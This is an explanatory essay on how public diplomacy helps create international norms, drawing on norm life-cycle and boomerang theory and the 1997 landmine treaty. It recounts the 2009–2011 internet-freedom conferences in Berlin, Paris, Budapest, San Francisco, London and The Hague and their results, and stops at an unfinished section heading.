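# Public diplomacy and the making of AI norms, with the early internet-freedom conferences as precedent

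## What is public diplomacy, and how can it help to make a rule?

Public diplomacy is a government's effort to advance its aims by communicating with foreign publics, press and civil society, not only foreign officials. It includes international broadcasting, student exchanges, cultural centres, speeches aimed at foreign audiences, and conferences to which a foreign ministry invites activists and journalists as well as diplomats. Governments mostly use it to improve their country's standing or explain a policy. Some also use it to establish a norm, a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave, whether or not it is law.

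New technology prompts such attempts because companies and governments start using it long before anyone has agreed a treaty. Between 2009 and 2014 governments, companies and campaign groups held a series of conferences to promote "internet freedom", the claim that human rights, above all free expression, apply online and that states should not censor or cut off the internet. The rival claim, cyber sovereignty, is that each state may control the internet within its borders. Since 2023 governments have convened summits on artificial intelligence (AI) that use some of the same methods. To judge whether these efforts work, we need to explain how talking with foreigners could lead to a rule that people follow, and what we would expect to see if it had.

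### Negotiation, lobbying and propaganda

Public diplomacy addresses people who cannot make commitments for their side but may influence those who can. Negotiation takes place between people who can make such commitments, even when it happens outside the usual meetings of ambassadors. Marzouki and Calderaro (2022), in *Global Internet Governance*, use "internet diplomacy" for negotiation by both state and non-state actors over how the internet works. They open with the Danish foreign minister's announcement in January 2017 that Denmark would appoint a "digital ambassador" to deal with companies such as Google and Facebook. This was a new kind of negotiation, but the ambassador would still be dealing with decision-makers.

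Public diplomacy and negotiation often take place at the same meeting. Many meetings on technology are multistakeholder, meaning open to companies, civil society and technical experts as well as governments. In 2018, for example, the UN General Assembly set up a working group on state behaviour in cyberspace that was open to every member state and to representatives of business and civil society, while an older expert group on the same subject included diplomats from only 25 selected states. A delegate at an open meeting may negotiate a paragraph and address the foreign press on the same day, which is one reason it can be hard to tell afterwards what the meeting achieved.

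Lobbyists, like negotiators, deal directly with decision-makers, usually about one bill or contract and often in private. A company that asks a minister to delete a clause is lobbying. If it pays for a conference where journalists from thirty countries hear its case, its method is much closer to public diplomacy, although the term strictly covers only governments.

Propaganda is harder to separate from public diplomacy, since propagandists also address foreign publics on a government's behalf. The usual distinction is that public diplomacy is meant to be honest and to let its audience answer back. Nye (2008), in *Public Diplomacy and Soft Power*, argued that good public diplomacy depends on credibility, self-criticism and civil society, so a government that admits its failings and lets independent groups speak should persuade more people than one that does neither. The line has since become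 less clear. Nye (2019), in *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited*, noted that authoritarian states were using new cyber technologies to disrupt politics in democracies, and that this raised questions about where soft power stops. A rough test is whether the message would still work if the audience knew who had paid for it and what the sender had left out.

### Soft power, strategic narrative and soft law

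Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, coined the term "soft power" around 1990 for the ability to get what one wants by attraction, without force or payment. In Nye's account, a country's soft power comes from its culture, values and policies, and the country uses public diplomacy to promote it. For example, a foreign student might come to admire the host country's courts, then go home and argue for similar ones. Governments can also weaken their soft power. *Issue #131* of a reading list for teachers of diplomacy (Gregory, 2025) collected dozens of articles on the second Trump administration's cuts to the State Department, exchange programmes and the broadcaster Voice of America.

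A strategic narrative is a story about the past, present and future that a political actor tells to shape how others see an issue. The idea comes from the political scientists Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle. For example, a 2025 study of Xi Jinping's speeches by Mitchell Hobbs and colleagues, which Gregory summarises, found that Xi used stories from national history to get audiences to identify with China's aims, and relied less on open argument. People in different places care about different things and give the same thing different meanings, a fact that *Strategic narrative and public diplomacy*, a later chapter in the same line of work, puts at the centre of politics. This is a built-in weakness of the method, because the speaker has little control over what listeners in Lagos or Jakarta take the story to mean.

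Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations and codes of conduct. The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. States did not agree on the two binding covenants that followed until 1966, and by then campaigners had been quoting the declaration at governments for eighteen years. Much of what diplomats produce on new technology is soft law, because states can agree on it quickly and signing commits them to little. Sceptics distrust it for the same reasons.

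### The life cycle of a norm

The standard account of how a norm spreads among states comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. The paper draws mainly on the history of women's suffrage and of the laws of war, and describes three stages with a threshold between the first two.

Norms start with persons, groups or states that work to get them accepted, which Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and the other founders then had to convince commanders that captured medics were not spoils of war. A new norm always has to overcome some older expectation like this. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and a frame, a way of naming and describing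 the problem that makes the old practice look wrong. Campaigners against the cutting of girls' genitals made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They won many more supporters once they called it mutilation and placed it under violence against women.

A norm "tips" once norm entrepreneurs have persuaded a critical mass of governments to adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this rarely happens before about one-third of all states have done so. Women's suffrage reached that point in 1930, when twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, had given women the vote. That took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, but some forty-eight more states followed in the next twenty years. A third of today's 193 UN members would be about 65.

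Finnemore and Sikkink offered the one-third threshold as a tentative hypothesis, and admitted that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or could predict when it would. They also held that some states matter more than others. A state is critical to a norm if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. For example, a pledge to give up a weapon means little until the countries that make the weapon join. Other states matter because of their moral standing. Sixty-five signatures would reach the threshold but accomplish little if the governments signing had nothing at stake.

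Once a norm passes the threshold, a norm cascade begins, in which many states adopt the norm quickly, largely because others have. Before 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" attributes this to active socialisation, in which governments, campaign networks and international organisations praise states that conform and censure those that do not, sometimes backing this with money or sanctions. Leaders respond because they want to belong, to be well thought of and to have legitimacy. The desire for legitimacy explains why addressing a foreign public might help. Citizens judge their own government partly by what people in other countries say about it, so criticism from abroad can weaken a ruler at home.

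The final stage is internalisation, when people stop debating the norm and follow it without thinking. Few people now argue about whether armies should spare medics, for example. Much of this happens through professional training, as when military instructors teach recruits the laws of war.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance did not, although several of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. The most specific explanation that Finnemore and Sikkink review comes from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck. They argued that campaigns work best across cultures when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, particularly where the chain from cause to injury is short, or when they concern legal equality of opportunity. Other scholars add that clear and specific norms are more likely to succeed than vague ones. Richard Price, who has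 studied weapons bans, doubts that the issue itself matters much, arguing that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that no one has banned.

### Pressure from outside: the boomerang

The life cycle describes how governments influence one another. Keck and Sikkink's book *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) deals with activists whose own government will not listen. In the "boomerang" pattern, as Sikkink restated it in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (2005), these activists look for allies abroad, both campaign groups and governments, who press the activists' government from above. The domestic groups supply most of the early information and impetus. Argentina under the military government of 1976 to 1983 is a familiar case. Families of abducted people got almost nowhere in the courts, so they took their evidence to foreign campaign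 groups, foreign governments and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, and the United States cut military aid to the regime.

Sikkink and Thomas Risse then extended the boomerang model into a "spiral" of five phases. A government represses its critics, denies the charge when foreigners raise it, makes tactical concessions, accepts the norm in its laws and official statements, and finally follows it in practice. A government can stop at any phase, and a visitor may easily mistake tactical concessions for the final one.

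Sikkink sorted cases by whether domestic and international institutions are open to activists. The boomerang pattern appears where domestic institutions are closed and international ones are open. Where both are closed, activists have little chance. Where both are open, they can work inside and outside official bodies at once. Where domestic institutions are open and international ones are closed, activists go abroad only to defend what they have already won, as environmental and labour groups did when they feared that the World Trade Organization would override national laws. These categories are relative and vary by issue as well as by country. For example, a democracy with an amnesty law is closed to anyone who wants to prosecute past abuses.

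International groups can also start campaigns themselves. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes groups that do this when they are blocked in international policy, and then recruit local partners. From a distance, these campaigns look much like those started locally, with local activists speaking in public and foreign organisations supporting them. The two kinds differ in who chose the demand, and therefore in how far the campaign can claim to represent the people it names.

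### From attention to changed conduct: six steps

Together, the life cycle and boomerang models suggest a chain of six steps by which public diplomacy could produce a rule. The table describes each step and what would count as evidence that it happened.

| Step | What happens | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People abroad begin to treat the matter as a problem | Press coverage, parliamentary questions or new official posts in countries that had ignored it |
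| Framing | The promoters' way of describing the problem wins acceptance | Officials and journalists outside the campaign use its terms, and opponents have to argue within them |
| Public commitment | A government or company promises to follow the norm | A signature, declaration or pledge with a published text |
| Peer pressure | Those who have promised press those who have not, or who have broken their word | Criticism on the record, conditions on aid or trade, and excuses from the target |
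| Adoption by an institution | A body with staff and procedures writes the norm into its rules | A treaty in force, a statute or a standard, with someone responsible for deciding what counts as a violation |
| Changed conduct | The actor does something it would not otherwise have done | Records from before and after, ideally set beside similar actors who made no promise |

Public diplomacy bears most directly on attention, framing and peer pressure, where the audience is wide. Commitment and adoption usually need negotiators as well.

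The order can vary. Finnemore and Sikkink found that in most cases institutions take up a norm before the cascade, because a written rule makes clear what a violation is and who should object. Women's suffrage spread without such a rule. Some steps may never happen, as when a government changes its conduct under pressure without signing anything.

A signature proves public commitment but nothing else in the table. It does not show that the campaign's framing persuaded anyone, since a minister may sign to please an ally, get a trade concession or gain publicity. It also does not show that the country will act differently. A country with no nuclear industry can promise never to export reactors and keep that promise without changing its behaviour. The final step therefore compares the actor's conduct with what it would have done anyway, and counting signatories reveals little about that difference.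 Finnemore and Sikkink likewise defined the existence of a norm separately from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Signatures are still useful because critics can compare a government's actions with the text it signed, and pointing out such gaps is much of what norm entrepreneurs do.

Excuses deserve more weight than they usually get as evidence of a norm, because a government has no reason to explain itself unless it feels that others expect it to act differently. When the United States gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as a sign that a norm against the mines was emerging.

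The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows the whole chain. Armies had long regarded such mines as ordinary equipment and a cheap way to guard a line. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Campaigners drew attention to the issue with photographs of people maimed by mines, and framed the mine as a weapon that goes on injuring civilians long after a war ends. Canada invited willing governments to commit to a ban, and by May 1997 about 60 supported one, close to a third of all states. Pressure on the others then grew. Britain and France, both producers, joined them in mid-1997, and the support of Nelson Mandela's South Africa was influential, especially in Africa. In December 122 states signed. The treaty came into force in 1999 and gave the norm an institutional form by requiring members to destroy their stocks within four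 years, clear mined land within ten and report each year on their progress. Members have changed their conduct as well, destroying more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

### The realist objection

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, would read that story differently. They think governments adopt norms that suit their interests, or that stronger states press on them, and add the moral arguments afterwards. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty. Perhaps most of the states that did join had little need of mines, in which case the campaign did not change what they wanted. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. A realist would say they kept the norm while it posed little risk to them and dropped it when Russia's war in Ukraine made it dangerous.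 "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change", which set out the norm life cycle, partly agrees. It accepts that norms held by successful Western states spread more easily, that material sanctions and incentives reinforce diplomatic pressure, and that bodies such as the World Bank have leverage over poor countries. The boomerang, too, works only if a government with some power chooses to support foreign activists.

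Finnemore and Sikkink make two replies. First, if norms merely followed power, the great powers should have led on women's suffrage, but the pioneers were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. Second, norms and self-interest can both explain what a state does. Norm entrepreneurs calculate carefully how to change other people's idea of their own interest. Dunant's colleagues, for example, persuaded generals that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning battles. Evidence that a state followed a norm out of self-interest therefore does not show that the norm had no effect, because the norm may have shaped what the state took its interest to be.

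The historical reply is the stronger one. The argument about interests is plausible but close to unfalsifiable, because if self-interested compliance counts for the norm as readily as selfless compliance does, it is hard to think of compliance that would count against it. The argument also depends on persuasion, and its proponents concede that their field had no good theory of how persuasion works. Later experiments supply some of what was missing. The best cases for telling the two views apart are those where a government makes a real sacrifice that no change in its security, wealth or alliances would explain. For the landmine treaty, such a case would be an exposed country that gave up mines its generals still wanted. Finland, with its long Russian border, came close when it joined in 2012, but it has since left the treaty.

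Even the departures from the treaty do not settle whether a norm exists. The governments that left followed the treaty's own procedure, explained themselves in public, and said they would still protect civilians in war. On Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, people behave this way when a norm exists, though it did not keep those countries in the treaty.

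## What were the early internet-freedom conferences?

Six meetings between November 2009 and December 2011 set the pattern for the internet-freedom campaign. Google ran two with partners, governments ran three, and a campaign group ran one.

| Meeting | Place and date | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking Borders | Berlin, 3 November 2009 | Google and Reporters without Borders, a press-freedom group |
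| Meeting on the internet and freedom of expression | Paris, 8 July 2010 | French and Dutch foreign ministers |
| Internet at Liberty | Budapest, 20–22 September 2010 | Google and Central European University |
| Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference | San Francisco, 25–26 October 2011 | Access (now Access Now), a digital-rights group |
| London Conference on Cyberspace | London, 1–2 November 2011 | British foreign secretary |
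| Freedom Online | The Hague, 8–9 December 2011 | Dutch foreign minister |

### The task force, Google and Clinton's speech

In February 2006 Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, created the Global Internet Freedom Task Force to coordinate the State Department's work on the subject. The *Global Internet Freedom Task Force (GIFT) Strategy* (US State Department, 2006) committed officials to monitoring censorship abroad, protesting to the governments responsible and expanding internet access in developing countries. The department also announced $500,000 in grants for new ways to combat censorship. Most of this was ordinary diplomacy between governments. At the task force's first event, in January 2007, Under Secretary of State Paula Dobriansky asked companies and non-governmental organisations for practical proposals (Dobriansky, *Conference on Global Internet Freedom*, 2007).

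Internet freedom became a much more prominent subject in January 2010. Google had run a censored version of its search engine in China since 2006. On 12 January it announced that a cyber attack from China had targeted it and more than twenty other American companies, and that outsiders had routinely accessed the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. In an update of 22 March, *A new approach to China* (2010), Google announced that it had stopped censoring its results and was sending Chinese users to its Hong Kong site.

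Hillary Clinton, by then secretary of state, spoke on internet freedom at the Newseum, a museum of journalism in Washington, nine days after Google's first announcement. Clinton (2010), in *Internet Freedom*, started from the four freedoms Franklin Roosevelt named in 1941 (of speech and of worship, from want and from fear) and added a fifth, the "freedom to connect". She meant that governments should not stop people from connecting to the internet, to websites or to each other. She compared censorship to the Berlin Wall, and online videos and blogs to the forbidden pamphlets of the Soviet bloc. She named China, Tunisia, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Egypt as offenders, asked China to investigate the attack on Google openly, and revived the task force.

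Hillary Clinton's 2010 speech on internet freedom was public diplomacy in almost every detail. The audience included ambassadors, visitors from China, Iran, Lebanon, Colombia and Moldova on a State Department exchange about internet freedom, and Bassem Samir, an Egyptian activist whom the police had detained the week before. The American embassy in Seoul published a web page about the speech, *U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's Remarks on Internet Freedom* (2010), with a video and a magazine on new media. On the day of the speech, Human Rights First (2010), an American campaign group, called it a major turning point.

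Some of the audience were less satisfied. Courtney Radsch of Freedom House, another campaign group, asked what "teeth" the policy would have, given that companies exist to make a profit. Clinton replied that common rules would serve business in the long run, but did not name a penalty. A lobbyist for technology firms asked what the department would do if China jailed an American company's local staff for refusing to hand over information. Clinton said the department would speak out on individual cases and keep talking to Beijing. Her speech drew attention to the campaign and framed its cause, but she left enforcement to later discussion.

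### Berlin: an anniversary and a prize

Google had used the Berlin Wall in the same way two months before Clinton did. Google and Reporters without Borders held Breaking Borders in the week before the twentieth anniversary of the Wall's fall. Their *Call for Nominations "Breaking Borders Award"* (2009) gave the aim as celebrating free expression and sending "a clear message to repressive regimes". Google (2010) reported that attendees, including politicians, policy makers, journalists and "netizens", all agreed on the importance of free expression to democracy. They had no text to sign, so this agreement was easy to reach.

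The event continued through its prize. The organisers had planned to choose the winners themselves, but Google then brought in Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, and the news company Thomson Reuters, and an international jury chose instead. Google's *Honoring those who give voice to the silenced* (2010) describes how three groups received $10,000 each on 6 May 2010 in Santiago, Chile, where activists from 60 countries were attending a Global Voices summit. Kubatana, a Zimbabwean site, published human rights reports and had built software that gave people information through recorded menus on their mobile phones. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism had trained reporters for twenty years. The third winner, BOSCO, ran a solar-powered network linking schools and health centres in northern Uganda, which was closer to development work than to the fight against censors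 that the organisers had announced.

### Paris: a code of conduct for exporters

The Franco-Dutch plan began with a narrower problem, the sale of censorship equipment by European firms. In October 2009 the Dutch foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen (2009), wrote to his Swedish counterpart, Carl Bildt, suggesting that the European Union could require licences to export internet filters to Iran and ask telecoms companies to follow a non-binding code of ethics. He proposed basing the code on the Global Network Initiative, in which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! had joined human rights groups and academics to set principles for dealing with government demands.

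Both ministries also tried to influence public opinion. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of its parliament, that it had held an international conference for bloggers and human rights defenders in April 2010. In May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner (2010), argued in *The Internet*, an article in *Le Monde*, that the internet had become a critical matter for international policy. Eight days after the article's date, an adviser sent a translation to senior staff at the State Department, and Clinton's chief of staff forwarded it to her. The article had reached a foreign decision-maker, as such writing is meant to, although the US government already agreed with Kouchner.

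The two ministers met in Rotterdam on 25 June and, according to Telecompaper's *Franco-Dutch initiative for freedom of expression online*, agreed to work for an international code of conduct. Their joint statement, which Franck Martin (2010), in *Internet Freedom*, posted to an Internet Society mailing list, announced a "pilot group" of governments, international organisations, NGOs, activists and internet businesses. It had four objectives:

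- a code of conduct for companies that export filtering and jamming technology
- an international mechanism to monitor whether states kept their promises on free expression online
- aid for "cyber-dissidents"
- a possible legal guarantee of the internet's universality

About 60 people attended the group's first meeting at the French foreign ministry on 8 July, including officials from Google and Microsoft and representatives of Amnesty International and other NGOs. AFP's *France, Netherlands seek to halt Internet censorship* (2010) shows that the hosts allowed criticism of French companies. Jean-François Julliard of Reporters without Borders accused the French firm Alcatel of selling bugging equipment to Myanmar and questioned France Télécom's investments in Morocco and Tunisia. He also accused the American firm Cisco of selling equipment to China.

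The official communiqué, which Christian de Larrinaga sent to the same mailing list (*Internet Freedom*, 2010), was milder than the June statement. The ministers had proposed a code for exporters, but participants agreed instead on better enforcement of the existing rules of corporate responsibility. The monitoring mechanism had become a network of existing projects, and participants thought current international law already seemed to supply the framework. France and the Netherlands still hoped a ministerial meeting in October would produce guidelines for exporters. A second meeting was to follow in the Netherlands before the end of the year.

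Reports differ on how many governments attended in July. The communiqué gives 17, AFP reported "some 20 countries", and a French statement to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2010) refers to about twenty governments. According to OpenNet Initiative's *Foreign Ministers to Meet and Discuss Internet Freedom Issues* (2010), 17 governments attended in July, and the foreign ministers of twenty states were due to meet in October. The best figure for July is therefore 17. The higher numbers look like rounding, perhaps with some confusion between the two meetings.

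### Budapest: training, publicity and debate

Google's second conference was much larger. Google (2010) counted more than 300 participants from 74 countries, among them bloggers, activists, academics, officials and business people. Many came from the Middle East, and some from the Iranian and Chinese diasporas. Google's stated aim was to bring together people who wanted to promote free expression online and to build constituencies behind particular causes, including personal security online, transparency by companies and governments, and protecting "platforms like Google" from liability for what their users posted. This last cause, which Google stated openly, served its commercial interest as well as free speech, since a platform that can be sued over each post has good reason to delete anything doubtful.

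The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, preserved the programme in *Internet at Liberty 2010* (2010). On the first afternoon, activists could choose between training workshops on organising tools, lobbying for policy change, getting round censorship, and protecting their own security and privacy. The teachers were mostly practitioners. Walid al-Saqaf, who ran a Yemeni news site, taught circumvention alongside researchers and exiles. Bev Clark of Kubatana, which had won one of the Berlin prizes, taught organising with a manager from YouTube.

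The next two days were for policy. Swedish and French foreign ministry representatives discussed the difficulties governments face, and then executives from Google and Facebook discussed those of industry. Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer on internet policy and a frequent critic of the companies, chaired both sessions. NDN's *Choosing Evils* (2010) recounts that in the second session, Richard Allan of Facebook described decisions on removing content as a choice between two evils. Facebook had refused Pakistan's demand to delete a group called "Draw Mohammed Day", and Pakistan then blocked the whole site for several days. Other sessions dealt with privacy, national security and corporate duties. On the first evening, participants could join one of twelve dinners on set topics, such as the Chinese internet or platform liability.

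Google streamed the conference and reported an audience of more than 3.3 million people for its live blog. It also used the event to launch its first transparency report, on government demands. In the opening speech, Google's David Drummond read an email from an activist whom officials had refused permission to travel. The activist wrote that the officials treated words like "liberty", "internet" and even "university" as dangerous. The email gave journalists a story about censorship that needed no technical explanation.

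Publicity conflicts with activist training, because an activist who becomes visible abroad may be in danger at home. *Internet at Liberty* (2010), a participant's blog post, describes the precautions at one conference. Nobody could attribute remarks to a named speaker or take a photograph without consent, and people could put questions to the speakers anonymously. The mood was gloomy. In a debate on whether people were overselling the internet as a force for political change, an Iranian blogger said that his tweets had forced the government to acknowledge his father's arrest. The Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov answered that such tools helped individuals but had not changed regimes, and that governments also used them to spread propaganda and find their opponents. According to the post, the Iranian authorities had used Nokia Siemens technology to catch the blogger's father. The participant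 thought the pessimists had much the stronger case, although Google, which paid for the debate, had promoted a hopeful message.

### How the Paris ministerial failed

A French foreign ministry official spoke at Budapest on 21 September. Eight days later President Nicolas Sarkozy wrote to Kouchner about the ministerial conference Kouchner had planned for 15 October. Sarkozy (2010), in *Letter Sarkozy Kouchner freedom expression internet*, accepted that states must protect free expression online, but he placed this in a much longer list that included privacy, copyright, crime and taxation. His goal was a "civilized Internet" that would not be a lawless zone. He wanted the conference to promote France's own regulation, "especially the Hadopi law", a "three strikes" system under which people who repeatedly copied films or music illegally could lose their internet connection.

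The letter put Kouchner in a difficult position, because he had invited governments to condemn states that cut people off from the internet, and his president now wanted to use the meeting to promote a law that did so. The law was meant to enforce copyright, not to censor political speech. But other governments could reasonably ask how France would respond if China described its own blocking as law enforcement.

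The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the letter on 21 October, by which time the conference had moved to 29 October. In the group's *Sarkozy Exports Repressive Internet* (2010), its spokesman Jérémie Zimmermann warned that the conference could become a "Trojan horse" for Sarkozy's view of the internet. According to an update of 30 October, the Dutch minister had announced that he would stay away and send an ambassador to state his government's opposition to three-strikes laws, and the conference was then postponed with no new date. The update calls him the minister of culture, probably by mistake, because the foreign minister was Kouchner's partner in the plan. Because the update comes from a campaign group with a stake in the story, the Dutch withdrawal may not have been the only cause of the postponement. Kouchner left the government in a reshuffle two weeks later,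 and the plan lost its sponsor.

Sarkozy took up his version of the project the following spring, when France held the presidency of the G8, a group of eight large economies. On 24 and 25 May 2011 he hosted an "e-G8" forum in Paris before the leaders' summit in Deauville. The guests were mainly government representatives and heads of technology companies. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Sarkozy called for governments to regulate the internet. Global Voices' *France* found no favourable comment on French-language blogs. It also relays a complaint by the weekly *Marianne* that the forum kept economic growth, security, cybercrime and Hadopi from Kouchner's agenda but dropped free speech. Reporters without Borders and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, were apparently the only campaign organisations invited. Reporters without Borders used its place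 to argue that democracies should defend free speech in France, Italy and Australia as readily as in Syria.

On the eve of the forum, the new Dutch foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, told an audience in Brussels that promoting internet freedom was vital (*Internet freedom part and parcel of freedom of expression*, 2011). Google was one of his hosts. The speech shows how far the Dutch and the other founder of the pilot group had diverged in less than a year.

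### San Francisco: the start of RightsCon

Brett Solomon of Access, who had taught one of the security workshops in Budapest, opened a conference of his own thirteen months later. By then the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, and the Egyptian government's shutdown of the internet in January 2011, had made the subject more urgent. *Internet role in human rights gets spotlight* (Chapman, 2011) reported that the conference aimed to work out principles to help technology entrepreneurs balance profit against the social effects of what they built. Access's announcement, which Michael Gurstein (2011) forwarded to another mailing list in *Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference*, describes private roundtables and public sessions, with a live stream of the plenaries, and lists Google, Facebook, Twitter, Mozilla, Yahoo!, Skype and AT&T among the sponsors.

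The speakers included American officials, company lawyers and people in legal danger. Global Voices' *Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference brings stakeholders to the Internet freedom table* (2011) describes a speech by Chiranuch Premchaiporn, the director of a Thai news site, who faced decades in prison because she had been slow to delete a reader's comment about the king. The Egyptian blogger Alaa Abd El-Fattah told the audience that a military court had summoned him, and the authorities jailed him after he went home. A speaker from Yemen introduced a live video link to a woman at a protest where ten people had died the day before. In the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference* (2011), a speaker from the institute noted that victims of the oil industry would normally be protesting outside such a gathering, whereas these activists had come to ask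 the companies to do more.

Participants also produced a text, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Silicon Valley Standard* describes as 15 principles drawn from 15 workshops and based on existing human rights law. It was a conference statement, so it did not bind any company.

The conference later took the name RightsCon and became the largest regular meeting on digital rights. Organisers reported more than 400 participants in 2011, though *Your testimonies shared at the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference* (2015), by the partner organisation World Pulse, gives 500. The 2012 meeting, in Rio de Janeiro, was about the same size. Attendance then rose to more than 700 in 2014, 2,500 in Toronto in 2018 and 2,750 in Tunis in 2019. Online meetings during the pandemic drew up to 9,300 people, but attending online is so easy that this figure is hard to compare with the others.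 In person, about 8,300 people from 169 countries registered for or attended the 2023 meeting in Costa Rica. For the 2025 meeting in Taipei, the figure was about 5,600 people from 154 countries.

### London: everyone in the room

A week after the San Francisco conference, the British government held a broader one on cyberspace, with internet freedom as only one part of the agenda. The foreign secretary, William Hague (2011), told Parliament that he was working with the International Chamber of Commerce, the Royal Institute of International Affairs and Wilton Park, the Foreign Office's conference centre. In his opening speech, *Foreign Secretary opens the London Conference on Cyberspace*, he offered seven principles as a starting point for "rules of the road". They covered free expression and privacy as well as crime, intellectual property and fair returns on investment. The programme had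 five themes: growth, social benefits, safe access, international security and cybercrime.

Before the event, the British government placed Hague's article, *The future of cyberspace*, with media in 39 countries, including China, Brazil and Nigeria, and he invited readers to send questions for the delegates through Facebook and Twitter. According to the UK government's *London Conference on Cyberspace* (2011), more than 700 participants attended from 60 countries and over 100 businesses. The speakers included David Cameron, Joe Biden, the founder of Wikipedia, a Yemeni activist and Russia's communications minister. Clinton had been due to give the main speech but, according to *Britain warns over Internet freedom at cyberspace talks* (2011), withdrew at the last minute.

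With Russia and China both represented, Hague warned governments against sponsoring cyber attacks but refused to name any, because he wanted the talks to be constructive. A government adviser had said two days earlier that Russia and China were certainly among those responsible. The conference ended with a chair's statement, which is a summary by the host that nobody signs. Hague reported broad support for free expression online and "no appetite at this stage" for a legally binding treaty. He promised further conferences in Hungary in 2012 and South Korea in 2013.

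### The Hague: fifteen signatures

The Dutch conference in December was in effect the second meeting that the Franco-Dutch group had promised for 2010, held a year late and with the United States as the leading partner. In his *Press Statement by the minister of Foreign Affairs Conference Freedom Online* (2011), Rosenthal announced that the meeting would create a coalition of states to keep the internet open. Clinton gave a keynote speech and, during the same visit, held private talks with Rosenthal on Burma, Iran and the Middle East, so public diplomacy again took place alongside ordinary negotiation.

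Companies, NGOs and bloggers took part in the discussion, but only governments could join the coalition. In *Freedom Online* (2011), Michael Posner, the American assistant secretary of state for human rights, counted 23 countries attending. Fifteen of them founded the Freedom Online Coalition by endorsing a declaration that Rosenthal had drafted. According to the coalition, they agreed to share information on violations of rights online, support people who use the internet to exercise their rights, and promote those rights in their diplomacy. They also promised to encourage policies against exporting technology for repression, a weaker measure than the export licences Verhagen had proposed in 2009, which could have blocked sales.

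Some of the commitments included funding. Rosenthal pledged one million euros for 2012, partly for networks that keep working when a government cuts off communications, and almost five million more from the Dutch Human Rights Fund by 2015. Posner announced a Digital Defenders partnership to help activists under threat, and said the United States had spent more than $70 million on internet freedom since 2008.

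### What each kind of host could say

Google could be blunt about governments. It needed no visa agreement or United Nations vote from Iran, so it could invite exiles and pay for lessons in evading censorship. It had also already given up its main Chinese business. But it could not promise anything on behalf of a state, and its own conduct was an awkward subject. At the San Francisco conference, Google's Bob Boorstin said everyone was there "because of the actions of governments". That was partly true, but it left out the companies' own decisions about whom to identify and what to delete. The Budapest conference did include sessions on privacy and corporate accountability, but Google, as the sponsor, had chosen the main frame, which presented states as the danger and platforms as their victims.

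Governments could sign declarations and spend public money, but what they could say depended heavily on whom they invited. In London, the British wanted states with opposing views to attend, so they did not say who was behind the attacks. In The Hague, the hosts gathered governments that broadly agreed, and the states that signed had the least to change. China and Russia, which were among the states whose conduct the norm was meant to alter, did not sign. Governments' own laws could also be an obstacle. The Paris conference failed over a French copyright law rather than anything a censoring government did.

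Access could criticise both sides. Its conference fell on the tenth anniversary of the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law, and participants discussed both the law and a decision by San Francisco's transit authority to switch off mobile service before a protest. MacKinnon showed photographs of Mark Zuckerberg, Steve Jobs and Google's founders, and attacked their companies for complying with government demands and making anonymity harder. Several of those companies were sponsoring the event, so sponsorship did not prevent criticism on stage, but it is harder to tell whether it softened the discussion in the private roundtables. Access's main weakness was that it could offer only publicity and a good guest list, so it could not oblige anyone to act on its 15 principles.

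The three kinds of host drew many of the same participants. Boorstin opened the workshops in Budapest and spoke in San Francisco. Allan represented Facebook in Budapest and London, and MacKinnon was on the programme in Budapest and San Francisco. This overlap helped ideas spread quickly between meetings, but it also makes agreement between the conferences weaker evidence of a spreading norm than it looks, because some of the same people took part in them.

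## What did the conferences achieve?

Four lasting results have a plausible link to the conferences: the Freedom Online Coalition, a United Nations resolution on human rights online, a fund for activists at risk, and the company transparency report. The table shows how far each result got along the six steps from attention to changed conduct, and how strong the evidence is that a conference caused it.

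| Result | Furthest step reached | Evidence that a conference caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition and its founding declaration | Public commitment, with a little peer pressure | Strong: governments founded it at the conference in The Hague |
| Human Rights Council resolution 20/8 | Adoption by an institution, in a text that binds nobody | Weak: diplomats in Geneva had begun the work before the coalition existed |
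| Digital Defenders Partnership | Changed conduct by donors, who paid for it | Strong: officials announced it in The Hague and launched it at the next conference |
| Transparency reports | Changed conduct by companies, and later a legal duty | Weak: Google had already published an early version, and most companies copied it three years later |

The evidence is strongest for the two results that ask least of governments that censor.

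### The coalition and its declaration

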